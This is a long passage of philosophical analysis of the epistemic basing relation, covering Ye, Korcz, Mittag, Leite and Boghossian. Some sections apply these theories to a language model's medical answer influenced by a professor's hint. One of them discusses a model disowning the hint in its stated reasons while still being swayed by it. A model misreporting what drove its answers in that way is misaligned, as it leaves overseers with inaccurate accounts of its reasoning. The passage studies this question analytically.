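Ye can easily handle Plantinga's Sylvia example, since nobody in it thinks that seeing Sylvia is a sign of a sore leg, but her rivals can handle it easily too. Turri, for instance, requires that R's causing the belief manifest a cognitive trait, which he defines as a disposition or habit to form or sustain beliefs and similar attitudes in certain circumstances. Examples include trusting what others say and reasoning in a certain pattern. Seeing Sylvia doesn't cause the belief about leg pain through any such trait.

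In Ye's counterexample, *Late and Running*, Joe has a habit of running whenever he believes he is late for class, and whenever he runs, he believes that he is running. So he reliably comes to believe that he is running when he believes that he is late, but his being late is not his reason for believing that he is running.

Turri's article contains material for a reply. He says that R's causing the belief must manifest the trait; it isn't enough for the trait to manifest itself at some link in the chain. If a rousing performance of Mozart inspires a pianist to take up dancing, her eventual pirouette does not manifest her musical ability. Similarly, Joe may have a habit of running and a habit of noticing that he runs, but no single habit that takes him from one belief to the other. Ye expects the objection that the causal chain passes through Joe's physical running, and answers that ordinary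 inferences also pass through purely physical events in the brain. This answer seems inadequate, because events in the brain are presumably how a person carries out an inference, whereas Joe's running is what he observes. If a friend held him back, he would still believe that he was late but not that he was running.

*Epistemic Reasons II* adapts an example of Boghossian's that has no such detour. Whenever a pessimist thinks that some food is good, his character causes him to think that so much food is bad. The good food isn't his reason for this belief. Turri could say, as he does about Sylvia and the sore leg, that the pessimist doesn't *trust* that good food indicates bad food. But trusting that R indicates P is much like believing that R supports P. If Turri's cognitive traits include this kind of trust, his theory is close to Ye's. If they are only habits of forming one belief after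 another, the pessimist is a counterexample to his theory.

Ye also considers a simpler conjunctive theory, which she compares to Moser's. On this theory, R and the supporting belief jointly cause the belief that P, and neither has to explain why the other has its effect. Her counterexample is someone who thinks that the room is hot and that this supports the claim that he is perspiring. The two thoughts together excite him, the excitement makes him perspire, and he notices that he is perspiring. Both thoughts helped to cause his belief, but the heat of the room is not his reason for it. A defender could add that he must also take the two thoughts together to support his conclusion. But a similar counterexample could then be built from all three thoughts, and the defender would have to keep adding beliefs without end, as in a regress that Lewis Carroll described.

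Ye also objects that the simpler theory makes the supporting belief look like one more premise. If R and the supporting belief both simply contribute to the result, there is no obvious reason to call only R the basis. When someone infers Q from P and "if P then Q", philosophers usually count those two propositions as the bases, and acceptance of the rule of inference as something that enables the person to use them. Ye can explain this difference because, on her theory, the premises trigger the conclusion and the supporting belief structures the transition.

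### The tea-leaf detective

A person can meet Ye's conditions and still reason badly. In her version of Turri's tea-leaf case, fingerprints and testimony persuade a detective that John is the murderer because he takes them to support that conclusion. But he takes them to support it only because of what he read in the tea leaves.

Ye keeps most of the view that Turri attacked with the tea leaves example. She requires a justified belief to be *properly* based on a good reason, which means that the supporting belief must also be justified. The detective's belief is based on his evidence but not properly based on it. She says the same of a reasoner much like Mr. F.A. Lacy, whose rule would have let him conclude anything. The section "Is a supporting belief too much to ask?" discusses two worries about requiring justified supporting beliefs, one about a regress and one about children.

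Both cases could be explained by a bad disposition to move from R to P, so they don't show that basing requires a supporting belief. *Epistemic Reasons II* favours a view of this kind, on which a person must *treat* R as a reason, and doing so consists in having a certain competence. A person can treat R as a reason without having any beliefs about reasons, just as a cat can treat something as prey without having the concept of prey. Ye therefore needs an argument for preferring the explanation that appeals to belief, and the argument she gives is based on higher-order defeat.

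### The drugged coffee

Higher-order evidence concerns the state of one's own thinking, not the question one is thinking about. Suppose that a detective correctly concludes from the fingerprints that Jack is a murderer. He then gets evidence that somebody has slipped him a drug that impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. He no longer seems justified in his belief. But whether he has taken a drug has nothing to do with whether Jack killed anyone, and the fingerprints still point to Jack.

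According to Ye, some philosophers respond by denying that the detective loses any justification. David Christensen concludes that the detective faces a dilemma because rationality requires him both to follow his evidence and to give up the belief. Declan Smithies and Han van Wietmarschen offer a less drastic explanation, that the detective still has propositional justification but can no longer properly base his belief on the fingerprints. Ye agrees but thinks that neither of them adequately explains what proper basing is. On her own theory, the belief is no longer properly based because the news about the coffee makes the detective unjustified in believing that the fingerprints support Jack's guilt.

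She argues that a disposition can't replace the supporting belief. A disposition to believe P given R is defective if it is unreliable, and the news doesn't make the detective's disposition unreliable. People with such fingerprint evidence against them are as likely to be guilty as before. The news also doesn't give the detective good reason to *think* the disposition unreliable. Similarly, a mathematician who learns that she may have been drugged has reason to doubt her proof, but what she learns doesn't make her theorem much more likely to be false.

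Someone might reply that the detective may keep the disposition but should not act on it today. Ye agrees that it can be fine to have a disposition but wrong to act on it in a particular case. For example, someone disposed to help those in need shouldn't help a terrorist. But she asks why the detective shouldn't act on his disposition. The natural answer is that his belief would be unjustified, but the disposition was supposed to explain why it would be unjustified.

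Her argument depends on describing the disposition very narrowly, as a tendency to go from these fingerprints to this suspect. The detective also has a broader habit of working out what forensic evidence shows, and the news about the coffee gives him reason to think that this habit is unreliable at the moment. Turri's examples of cognitive traits are mostly broad habits, so a dispositional theorist can reasonably choose the broader one. The theorist can also draw on Blake-Turner's account, in which treating R as a reason involves being disposed to stop relying on R when one gets evidence that undercuts its support.

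Even if Ye is right about the narrow disposition, her argument is only about good basing. Before the news arrived, the detective based his belief that Jack was guilty on the fingerprints. If he ignores the news, he still bases it on them, though he no longer should. This change doesn't show that he needed a supporting belief for the fingerprints to be his reason in the first place. A causal theorist could accept everything Ye says about the coffee and put it into a separate account of when basing is good.

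That account might not require an actual supporting belief either. It could say that a belief is properly based on R only if the person *would be* justified in believing that R supports P, whether or not she has ever considered it. The detective met this condition before he heard about the coffee, but not afterwards. Ye's remaining advantage is simplicity. If basing already involves a supporting belief, she only has to add that this supporting belief is justified. That is some reason to prefer her theory, but not a strong reason to deny that people without supporting beliefs can believe things for reasons.

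A different detective would test Ye's view of basing itself. When he hears about the coffee, he stops believing that the fingerprints support Jack's guilt, but he can't stop believing that Jack is guilty, and the fingerprints sustain that belief. It is natural to say that the fingerprints are still his reason and that he is being irrational. Ye's definition could be read as requiring him to have the supporting belief now, which would imply that the fingerprints are not his reason. It could also be read as allowing the structuring cause to lie in the past, just as a computer mouse goes on working after its engineers retire. On that reading, it may be enough that his former belief set up the link between the fingerprints and his belief in Jack's guilt.

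### Deviance one level up

Ye explains why R causes the belief by citing another cause, the supporting belief. A variation on the perspiring case suggests that the supporting belief could also operate in the wrong way. In it, a nervous lecturer has long believed that a hot room is a sign that she is perspiring, and this belief has made her dread hot rooms. Today she thinks that the room is hot, panics and starts to perspire. She feels the damp on her collar and concludes that she is perspiring.

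The heat of the room is R, and the lecturer's belief that it is hot triggered the chain that led to her conclusion. Her supporting belief explains why the chain exists, since the heat would not have frightened her without that belief. Both of Ye's conditions seem to be satisfied, but her reason for thinking she is perspiring is the damp collar, not the heat. Her supporting belief may also be justified, in which case the theory implies that her conclusion is *properly* based on the heat.

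Ye can't exclude the case by pointing to the panic, because she holds that no feature of the route makes it deviant. She could say that the supporting belief must structure the transition in the right way, but then she would need to explain what the right way is. She could instead borrow from Turri and require that R's causing the belief *manifest* the supporting belief. This would exclude the case, because the lecturer's conclusion manifests her fear, not her view about what heat is evidence for. *Epistemic Reasons II* proposes a similar condition, but with treating R as a reason, rather than believing that R supports P, as what must be manifested.

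Blake-Turner describes a worry about all such proposals. They require us to distinguish manifesting a disposition from merely behaving in accordance with it, and we may be unable to do that without first solving the problem of deviance. One answer he gives is that many things besides beliefs manifest dispositions. A fragile vase that shatters on the floor manifests its fragility. In an example he takes from Ernest Sosa, a demon who hates to see fragile things hit the floor blasts the vase with a ray at the moment of impact, so its shattering doesn't manifest its fragility. If we can tell these cases apart, we have some grip on the distinction before we apply it to beliefs. Turri likewise observes that causal accounts of murder and of seeing face the problem of deviance, and few people would reject those accounts for that reason. The lecturer case therefore doesn't refute the idea behind Ye's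 theory, but it does show that the theory needs the same unexplained notion as Turri's.

### What the theory requires of the rash

The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Ye's theory among causal theories because the theory requires R to cause the belief and doesn't treat the supporting belief as enough. It discusses Audi under doxastic theories, although he too requires both a cause and a supporting belief. Ye's label, "doxastic-causal", is also easy to confuse with "causal-doxastic", the encyclopedia's label for Korcz's theory, on which either one can be enough.

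Ye's theory is about people, so applying it to a language model extends it. For the model's answer to be based on the rash, the rash must affect the answer because the model believes that a rash after a new drug supports a drug reaction, which is answer B. If the professor's hint alone produced the answer, the answer is not based on the rash, however firmly the model believes that the rash supports B. It is also not based on the hint unless the model believes that the professor's opinion supports B, so the answer might have a cause but no basis. Ye accepts similar results for people, denying that anyone can base a belief on a wish that they think is irrelevant to whether the belief is true.

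Suppose instead that the rash did affect the answer. The engineers in the mouse example gave the computer its structure without giving it any beliefs. Training might similarly make a model more likely to answer "drug reaction" when a prompt mentions a rash, without giving it anything that counts as a belief about what rashes show. The model would then not meet Ye's second condition.

The professor's hint could also lead the model to believe that the rash supports B, and this supporting belief might then make the rash affect the answer. The model would be in much the same position as the tea-leaf detective, though with a better authority. Its answer would be based on the rash, and properly based on it if the professor's opinion justified the supporting belief. Deleting the hint might well change the answer, but that would not rule out the rash as the model's reason.

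## Korcz's theory: either a cause or a supporting belief

Conjunctive theories require both a cause and a supporting belief, but some people seem to believe for a reason with only one of the two. In Korcz's 1997 example, a bar feeds its patrons subliminal messages that it sells hot pretzels. He suggests that patrons who respond reliably to the messages may know that the bar sells pretzels. Yet they are unaware of the messages, so they have no view about whether these are a good reason to believe anything. Lehrer's lawyer is the opposite case, with a supporting belief but no causal link between the reason and the belief it supports.

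Korcz counts both as cases of believing for a reason. He concluded that a suitable cause or a suitable supporting belief might be enough, and that anyone who says this must explain why the two belong in one theory. He published his own disjunctive theory, which he calls causal-doxastic, in full in 2000. He had already summarized the main idea in *Abstract of Dr. Korcz's Ph.D. Dissertation*, where he says that if the reason does not cause the belief, only a supporting belief with "the appropriate causal history" can take the place of that causal link.

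### The two routes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a slightly simplified version of Korcz's theory, on which a person's belief that P is based on a reason R that she has at time t if and only if she believes P at t and meets at least one of two sets of conditions.

The causal route has two conditions:

- R is an internal cause or sustainer of her belief that P, or contributes to one.
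- She does not reject R at t.

The doxastic route has four:

- At t she believes, or is directly aware, that R is a good reason to believe P.
- The causal explanation of this supporting belief involves both R and her belief that P.
- R, her belief that P and any other reason behind the supporting belief are internal causes of it, and she does not reject them.
- She has no contrary belief about whether R is a good reason.

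A cause is internal if every link between it and its effect is a belief, a reason or an inference, where reasons include perceptions and sensations. Seeing Sylvia is therefore not the reason Plantinga's tea drinker believes that his leg hurts, because one of the links is a falling cup. Korcz admits that this doesn't fully solve the problem of deviant causes, since it is hard to specify which events are internal in the right way. Boghossian's pessimist illustrates the difficulty, because his thought that some food is good leads directly to his thought that so much food is bad. Unless his gloomy character counts as an external link, the definition makes the first thought his reason for the second.

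The definition also requires that the person still have R. Most people have forgotten how they learned that tigers are native to Asia. On Korcz's theory, whatever first convinced them is no longer a basis for their belief.

### Rejecting a reason

Someone rejects R when she believes that it is no longer a good reason for P and has no belief that contradicts this. In Korcz's example, someone reasons that all great poets are revolutionaries, that Pablo Neruda was a revolutionary, and that he was therefore a great poet. Later she realises that this doesn't follow. She also comes to believe that Neruda won the Nobel Prize in Literature and that all its winners are great poets. She believes throughout that Neruda was a revolutionary and a great poet, but her reasons for thinking him a great poet change.

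The example is persuasive partly because she has a new reason to replace the old one. The old reason has presumably stopped sustaining her belief, so a purely causal theory also implies that it is no longer her reason. The rejection clause makes a difference only if R still sustains the belief after the person has rejected R, as with the detective who stopped believing that the fingerprints supported Jack's guilt but couldn't stop believing that Jack was guilty. On Korcz's theory, the fingerprints are no longer his reason, and if he has no other, he believes in Jack's guilt for no reason. It seems more accurate to say that he is irrational because he believes it for a reason he himself thinks is bad.

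The proviso about contradictory beliefs covers people who don't notice that two of their beliefs concern the same thing. Suppose a woman thinks that Dr. Lee's word is a good reason to expect a hard winter and that her neighbour's word is not, unaware that Dr. Lee is her neighbour. She hasn't rejected his word in Korcz's sense, so if it sustains her belief that the winter will be hard, it is still her reason. If it doesn't, her belief that Dr. Lee's word is a good reason can't make it her reason, because she also believes that her neighbour's word is not a good one.

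### Where the supporting belief comes from

Ezekiel thinks that his faith supports his other beliefs only because Exidor told him so. Korcz requires a supporting belief to come from the reason and from the belief it connects to that reason. Ezekiel's supporting belief did not come from his faith or his expectation of a bus, so the expectation isn't based on his faith.

The same requirement gives a good result for Leite's driver's licence. Leite believes that the licence is evidence of where he lives because he knows how licences work. His belief that he lives there needn't have contributed to his belief about the licence, so the licence needn't be one of his reasons.

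It also helps with Ram Neta's character Roderick, whom Bondy and Carter discuss in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*. Roderick is dying, and his one consolation is his belief that he solved a famous problem about knowledge. A visitor proves that his solution fails. Roderick believes that this failure supports the conclusion that his life was worthless. He falls into despair, and the despair leads him to believe that conclusion. He doesn't infer it from the failure. Korcz can exclude the causal route because despair is not a belief, a reason or an inference. The doxastic route fails too, because Roderick had the supporting belief before he believed that his life was worthless.

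But timing then matters in Lehrer's case as well. The lawyer already believes his client is innocent when he goes back over the evidence, so this belief can help explain why he comes to see the argument's force. Suppose he had instead found the argument first, seen that it proved his client innocent, and been unable to believe the conclusion until he read the cards. His belief in the client's innocence would then have played no part in producing his supporting belief, so he would not base the first belief on the argument unless he thought the argument through again. It's hard to see why the order should matter so much.

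Miss Not, the juror who distrusts Mansour's face, is a more serious problem. If she understands the fingerprints only because she knows what fingerprints generally show, her belief in Mansour's guilt isn't based on them. But suppose she takes the fingerprints more seriously because she is so sure he is guilty. Both R and her belief that P then help to explain her supporting belief, so she can satisfy the doxastic route. On Korcz's theory, she can therefore base her belief on the evidence by handling it in a more biased way.

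### Two ways of taking account of evidence

Someone who accepts all of Korcz's verdicts may still wonder why basing should take two such different forms. Basing is presumably one relation, and a list of alternatives chosen to fit the examples wouldn't explain it. Korcz replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia that both routes are ways of taking account of what a reason shows. A reason can produce a belief directly, or the person can consider the reason and judge it good. Many people think this ability to reflect on our beliefs sets us apart from many other animals. Korcz says a purely causal theory would make such reflection superfluous.

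That seems too strong. When people judge that a reason is good, the judgement usually helps to sustain their belief, and a causal theorist can value it for that. Korcz's reply also doesn't distinguish between taking account of R when judging what R supports and taking account of R in believing P. Miss Not takes account of the fingerprints when she sees what they show, but she seemed not to take account of them in believing P.

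### Mittag's critique

Mittag (2002), in *On the Causal-Doxastic Theory of the Basing Relation*, concentrates on the doxastic route and leaves the causal one aside for lack of space. He points out that Korcz presents and evaluates the example of a lawyer before stipulating that the good reasoning has no causal influence on the lawyer's belief. When people find good reasoning for something they already believe, it normally comes to sustain their belief. Readers may assume that this happens to the lawyer too, which could be why they think his belief is based on the good reasoning.

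Mittag argues that propositional justification can explain why a lawyer who accepts the argument appears to have a better justified belief than Korcz's doubtful lawyer, who dismissed it because of what she saw in the cards. For instance, both lawyers may have the argument, while the doubtful one also has what she takes to be grounds for discounting it. This affects how much reason each of them has to believe in the client's innocence, but leaves open what either belief is based on. The case therefore may not provide further support, since the apparent difference in justification doesn't require the accepting lawyer's belief to be based on something better.

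Mittag also finds a logical mistake in what he calls the "argument from showing", which runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone could show that R justifies her belief, and her belief could be justified on the basis of R.
2. Someone could show that R justifies her belief even though R does not cause it.
3. So a belief could be justified on the basis of R even though R does not cause it.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the possibilities in the two premises may never occur together. Someone in a library could be reading, and someone could be asleep, but it doesn't follow that anyone could read while asleep. The argument would be valid if showing that R justifies a belief *always* made the belief justified on that basis. But a causal theorist has no reason to grant this, since Miss Not could explain the fingerprints perfectly to the other jurors.

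Ezekiel's supporting belief covers everything he believes. Suppose he had instead believed specifically that his faith was a good reason to think he had seen an armadillo. Mittag thinks that a defender of basing without causes should then say, other things being equal, that Ezekiel's belief about the armadillo was based on his faith. Korcz would disagree if this supporting belief also came from Exidor. Korcz's answer seems better, because one more announcement from Exidor wouldn't change why Ezekiel thinks he saw an armadillo.

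Mittag's objections weaken the case for the doxastic route but don't show that it is mistaken. Bondy and Carter later offered an example that avoids the first objection. A lawyer has good evidence that her client is innocent and, through skilled reasoning, recognises that it is good. But the brain scientists she works for have made all evidence about his guilt or innocence causally inert for her. She would make it effective if she could. Bondy and Carter stipulate that there is no causal link, so nobody judging the case can be assuming a hidden one. They judge that she still infers her client's innocence from the evidence, and they argue that such an inference is enough for basing.

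Their story doesn't explain why she believes that he is innocent. Whatever the explanation, she would presumably have believed him innocent even if the evidence had pointed the other way. If she knows this and wishes that the evidence were effective, she seems to be wishing that she based her belief on the evidence, which suggests that she doesn't yet. Those who agree will be left with Korcz's causal route, a causal theory with a clause about rejection.

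### A model that disowns the hint

Korcz's definition is about persons, so applying it to a language model takes a further step. Suppose the rash led the model to answer B, a drug reaction, but the model has no belief about what rashes show. On Ye's theory, the answer is not based on the rash, but on Korcz's it can be, as long as the model has registered the rash and the rash is an internal cause. The answer could likewise be based on the professor's hint, even if the model just tends to go along with professors.

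Now suppose that the hint alone changes the answer, but the model writes that a professor's opinion is no reason to diagnose a drug reaction. If the model believes this when it answers and has no contrary belief, it has rejected the hint, and its answer isn't based on the hint. The answer may then be based on nothing. If the model left the professor's opinion out of its list of reasons, the list would be correct, even though his opinion helped cause the answer. This seems to make it too easy for a model to avoid basing its answer on a bad reason, since it can disown the reason while still being influenced by it.

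The denial may not express a belief, or the model may also believe the opposite. The hint's influence might be a sign that the model thinks professors' opinions are good evidence. If it held contradictory beliefs, it would not have rejected the hint, so the hint would remain its reason. But we can't infer such a belief from every influence, because then nobody could reject a reason that still influenced them, and the rejection clause would never apply. To apply the clause, we need other evidence of what the model believes about professors, such as how it rates their opinions when judging somebody else's diagnosis.

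It is also unclear what "internal" means for a network. If it covered any influence within the network's calculations, it would include too much. For example, the hint mentions the letter B, and a model might tend to repeat a letter it has just read. The hint could then affect the answer even if the professor's opinion played no role. Korcz's own wording would exclude this influence, because copying a letter is not a belief, a reason or an inference.

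Counting only what happens inside the network would also exclude too much. A chain of thought passes through the surrounding program token by token, so part of the route from the rash to the answer lies outside the network. A similar problem arises when people do sums on paper, since ink isn't a belief or an inference either. It would be odd to deny that someone believes a total on the basis of the figures just because she wrote down the intermediate steps.

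Moore (2023) argues that basing is a relation between mental states at the psychological level, not a brain process. If something similar is true of models, tracing activations will not be enough to show which causes are internal. We would also need to know which of the network's states are beliefs or reasons, and some people will say that none are.

### Supporting beliefs from instructions and training

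A user might write in the prompt, "Treat the rash as decisive." If the model then believes that the rash supports B just because the user said so, its supporting belief is like Ezekiel's. Neither the rash nor the model's belief in the diagnosis produced this supporting belief, so it doesn't make the rash a reason by the doxastic route. But the instruction may also lead the model to rely on the rash, and the answer can then be based on the rash by the causal route. Similarly, when a patient takes her doctor's word that a blood result indicates anaemia, her conclusion is based on the result by the causal route, because the result leads her to it.

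The model may also follow the instruction without believing that the rash is decisive. If a judge tells jurors to disregard a confession, they can likewise leave it out of their deliberations while still thinking it is strong evidence.

An instruction to disregard a reason reveals a gap in the definition. Korcz restricts where a supporting belief may come from, but the encyclopedia's version doesn't restrict where the belief involved in rejecting a reason may come from. If Exidor announced that timetables are no reason to expect buses, Ezekiel would believe him, but the timetable might still cause him to go to the bus stop. The definition implies that the timetable would no longer be his reason for expecting the bus. Similarly, if a prompt convinced a model that professors' opinions are worthless, the hint could stop being the model's reason even though it still produced the answer. Korcz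 could require rejection to have a suitable origin too, but he would have to allow for someone who rejects her argument about Neruda because a logic teacher told her it was invalid.

Training also gives a model supporting beliefs from outside, if it has any, but medical schools do the same for doctors. A lecturer may have taught a doctor that rashes after new drugs suggest drug reactions. When the doctor applies this lesson and judges that a patient's rash supports that diagnosis, the rash helps to explain her judgement. A model could apply a lesson stored in its weights in the same way, so learning it in training doesn't make the model like Ezekiel. To satisfy Korcz's doxastic route, the model's belief in the diagnosis would also have to contribute to the judgement, as it might if the model settled on the diagnosis first and considered the rash afterwards.

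Developers could instead train a model to call a rash decisive regardless of the rest of the history, which would be closer to what Exidor does. An experimenter could test for the difference by changing the history so that the rash appeared a week *before* the first dose. A model that applies the medical lesson should no longer take the rash to support a drug reaction. If it still calls the rash decisive, the details of the rash probably had little influence on its supporting belief.

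## Is a supporting belief too much to ask?

Korcz's causal route lets someone believe P for reason R without a supporting belief, but Ye and Leite require one. Their requirement looks obvious in the case of Leite's gardener, an adult who has just been asked directly about his evidence and has no view on whether tunnels are a sign of moles. It looks less obvious for those who have never considered such a question. Some philosophers also think the requirement would make it impossible for anyone to believe something for a good reason.

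### Toddlers, dogs and plovers

A toddler hears the front door open and says "Dada!" Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, thinks the toddler knows her father is home and can hardly know it except by inference. A dog that grabs a ball when it hears the door seems to know something similar. Presumably neither has a concept of evidence. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, gives an example with older children. Luke sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree, thinks Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that Drew must be behind the hedge. This looks like reasoning, but Luke may not have the idea of one belief justifying another.

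Leite agrees that very young children and most animals can't meet the requirement. He replies that adults can have a kind of justification that two-year-olds can't, because adults can answer for what they believe. He supports this with an example of Carl Ginet's. A woman leaving a restaurant table tells her companion to eat her dessert, but he doesn't hear her over the noise. He eats it anyway. He was entitled to, but he can still be criticized because he didn't know that. Similarly, Leite thinks that if an adult draws a conclusion without taking her premise to support it, then from her own point of view she is only guessing.

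This is plausible as a claim about responsibility. But the man in the restaurant did not eat the dessert *because of* the offer, whereas the toddler expects her father because of the door. The example therefore doesn't show that she lacks a reason.

Ye replies that supporting beliefs are easier to have than they seem. Children don't need the term "evidence", since a belief of the form "if R then P" is close enough, and the belief doesn't need to be conscious. Some children won't have even this belief. Ye imagines a two-year-old who sees a tree and believes that it is there, but whose brain registers no general connection between experience and the world. She compares him to Joe, whose belief that he is late makes him run. She argues that if Joe's belief that he is late is not a proper basis for his belief that he is running, then the child's experience is not a proper basis for believing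 that the tree is there.

There are other possibilities besides brute causation and a belief about evidence. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018) recounts Hilary Kornblith's contrast between a frog and a piping plover. The frog will flick its tongue at a piece of birdshot as if it were a fly, no matter how many times an experimenter rolls one past. The plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but it stops doing this for a particular animal once it finds that animal harmless. Kornblith counts what the plover does as reasoning. The toddler may be more like the plover. If a neighbour began letting himself in every afternoon, she might stop saying "Dada!" at that hour without ever thinking about what doors indicate.

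Ye cannot count this flexibility alone as a supporting belief, because she insists that even an unconscious, dispositional belief that R supports P differs from a disposition to believe P given R. Her argument about the drugged coffee depends on that difference. She therefore needs to find something more in the child. The child might use the connection for other purposes, such as listening for the door when she wants to know whether her father is back. Some toddlers probably do this, so Ye's requirement may not be too much to ask of them.

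### Reasons outside awareness

Adults also seem to believe things for reasons they haven't noticed. *Inferential Transitions* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum 2017) describes someone so absorbed in reading Descartes that she doesn't consciously register her apartment door opening and shutting. A moment later she finds herself believing that her roommate is home. The roommate is rarely there, and the person at the door is more often the landlord, but he is out of the country. She seems to have used all these facts without being conscious of any of them. In an example from Smithies, someone goes to bed wondering how a friend will react to a forecast of rain, and wakes up knowing that the friend will cancel their bike ride.

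These cases are compatible with the requirement. If a reason can operate unconsciously, so can the belief that it is a good reason. Both people could also easily say afterwards why their evidence supports their conclusion. Leite also allows that someone may take something as a reason but, having repressed the thought, falsely deny it.

A case from research on hazing causes more trouble. Marcus endures a harsh initiation to join a fraternity and ends up liking it more than Trevor likes a similar one that he joined without hazing. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum favour the explanation that Marcus unconsciously reasons that he isn't stupid, that he would be stupid to go through this for a group that was less than excellent, and that the group is therefore excellent. They cite evidence that the effect disappears in people with a low opinion of themselves, as we would expect if "I'm not stupid" is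 one of the premises.

If someone asked Marcus whether his suffering was any sign of an excellent fraternity, he might well say no. A defender of the requirement can reply that Marcus has an unconscious supporting belief that contradicts his answer. But our only evidence for that belief may be the transition it is supposed to explain. If we credit people with a supporting belief whenever R leads them to P in an orderly way, we will never find a counterexample, but the requirement will no longer help us tell which transitions are cases of basing.

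### The tortoise's regress

In a dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895, a tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, but not the conclusion Z, which follows from them. Achilles asks him to accept another claim, C, that if A and B are true then Z is true. The tortoise agrees, has Achilles add C to the list of premises, and asks why he should accept Z now. Achilles then needs him to accept that if A, B *and* C are true then Z is true. This claim goes on the list too, and however long the list becomes, the tortoise never has to draw the conclusion.

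James Van Cleve used a similar regress to argue that justified inference doesn't always require a supporting belief. With R and P as the letters, the argument that Leite quotes from him runs as follows:

1. Someone is justified in believing R, R entails P, and she infers P from R.
2. Suppose that she isn't justified in believing P unless she is also justified in believing that R entails P.
3. Then it seems that she must also be justified in believing that if R is true and R entails P, P is true.
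4. The same demand arises again for the enlarged set of beliefs, and so on without end.
5. To avoid the regress, we must say that a suitable relation between R and P is sometimes enough, whether or not she has a justified belief about it.

Leite rejects the third step. The requirement is that the reasoner have a belief about how R bears on P. She would need another belief only if she used "R entails P" as a premise, inferring P from it and R together. He thinks Carroll's story shows that the supporting belief should not become a premise, as it does when Achilles adds his principle to the list of premises.

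In one of Leite's examples, someone sees litmus paper turn red and infers that the solution is acidic. She wouldn't draw this conclusion unless she believed that red litmus was good evidence of acid, but this belief isn't a further premise. We can sensibly ask her whether red litmus really is a sign of acid, but it would be very odd to ask whether red litmus, together with the fact that it is a sign of acid, is a sign of acid. Adding the supporting belief to her premises also wouldn't make her argument deductively valid, since good evidence can point to something false.

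Leite also argues that his opponents need the same distinction. A cautious person can clearly follow a policy of not inferring P until she has determined that her premises support it. If that finding became another premise each time, she would have to keep checking the enlarged set and would never reach a conclusion.

This is a good answer to Van Cleve, but it leaves open what makes a belief function as a principle and not a premise. Leite points out that the obvious test, asking what someone would do if she gave up the belief, doesn't distinguish the two. A rational person who believes P only because of R would stop believing P, or look for other support, if she gave up either R or the belief that R supports P. He thinks we can recognise the difference in particular cases without explaining it. Boghossian finds this unsatisfactory in a theory of inference, because a "background" belief is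 presumably one on which the conclusion isn't based, and basing is what we were trying to understand. Ye's explanation is that R triggers the new belief while the supporting belief structures the transition. But as we saw in the nervous lecturer example, a supporting belief can structure a transition in the wrong way.

Leite also concedes a point that helps his critics. To use her belief that R supports P, a person has to recognise that this belief is relevant to whether P is true. If this recognition were just another thought, she would need a further thought to see that *it* was relevant. At some point she needs an ability to move between thoughts, and Leite says that such abilities "do the heavy lifting". A critic will ask why they can't take her directly from R to P, without a supporting belief. Leite answers that someone whose abilities always operated blindly couldn't criticise her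 own reasons or let others examine them. That gives us reason to think that a responsible person has some supporting beliefs, but not that she needs one for every belief she holds for a reason.

### Where the justification comes to an end

Ye holds that proper basing requires a justified supporting belief, which can lead to a related regress. If that belief must also be properly based on another reason, the person needs a justified belief about how that reason supports it, and so on.

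Ye replies that some beliefs about support are basic. If someone asks me why I expect the sun to rise tomorrow, I will say that it has always risen before. If they ask why that is a reason, I may say that what has consistently been true in the past is likely to be true in the future. If they then ask why I believe *that*, I have no further reason to give. The same happens with modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "R" and "if R then P" to "P". Ye thinks we are justified in believing these rules even though we don't base those beliefs on anything.

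But running out of reasons doesn't make a belief justified, since a person can run out of reasons for a prejudice. Ye mentions the suggestion that accepting modus ponens is part of what we mean by "if". This may explain why we are justified in accepting it, but it is less clear how to extend it to induction. She also accepts that evidence of one's own impaired thinking can't defeat these basic beliefs, because on her theory such evidence works by undermining proper basing, so even the detective with the drugged coffee would stay justified in believing modus ponens.

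Basic beliefs are also general, but a supporting belief is about a particular R and P. *Against the Taking Condition* (McHugh and Way 2016) gives the example of believing that the fingerprints on a weapon support the conclusion that the butler did it. Someone who believes a general principle about fingerprints still seems to need an inference to apply it to this weapon and this butler. If every inference needs its own supporting belief, the regress starts again.

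Leite has an answer to this. If we read that Xanthippe is a human being, that if she is a human being she was born, and that she was therefore born, we see at a glance that the argument is valid, without having to derive this from a general rule. We could defend our judgement by citing modus ponens or working through a truth table, but we haven't yet based it on either. Leite thinks the judgement can still be justified because we have other beliefs that count in its favour. He says the same of the belief that a pencil's being dropped is good evidence that it will fall.

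This stops the regress, but it requires the belief about the pencil to be sensitive to a great deal of experience with falling objects without being based on any of it. A causal theorist may suspect that this sensitivity is just basing. Leite can deny this because he thinks basing involves taking on commitments, but someone who doesn't already share his view has little reason to agree.

### The taking condition

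Many of these difficulties come up again in the debate about Boghossian's taking condition, on which inferring means taking one's premises to support a conclusion and drawing the conclusion because of that. He proposes it because he thinks reasoning is something a person does with the aim of working out what her other beliefs support. He also thinks it explains why no ordinary person could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but an ordinary person couldn't see that without a proof.

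Boghossian had trouble saying what taking is. If it is a belief, it has to be justified, which raises the problem already described. If it is an intuition, a conscious impression that something is so, it may not need justification, but the person still has to apply it to the particular case. He also considered whether inferring is following a rule. Someone whose rule is to answer emails at once seems to treat the arrival of an email as a reason to reply. But to follow the rule, she must notice that an email has arrived and conclude that she should answer it, which is already an inference. He was eventually inclined to think that nobody can analyse rule-following in simpler terms.

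By 2018 Boghossian was more optimistic about these regresses. He held that the most basic takings come from intuitions, and that a taking can guide someone without a further inference. For example, a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left just plays one when it does. Boghossian thinks that quick inferences, such as the one from rain to wet streets, involve a tacit taking, even though there seems to be none. Similarly, someone with a new phone at first consciously follows the instructions for unlocking it. Later she unlocks it with her mind on other things, but she still grasps the instructions and can recall them when something goes wrong. He thinks children can satisfy the condition too, and conjectures that they acquire a general notion of "following from" at about three or four, though he admits that he doesn't know the empirical research.

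He adds that takings resemble beliefs but differ from them because we can't get basic takings from testimony or inference. So even if Boghossian is right, inference requires something very like a supporting belief, but not the belief itself.

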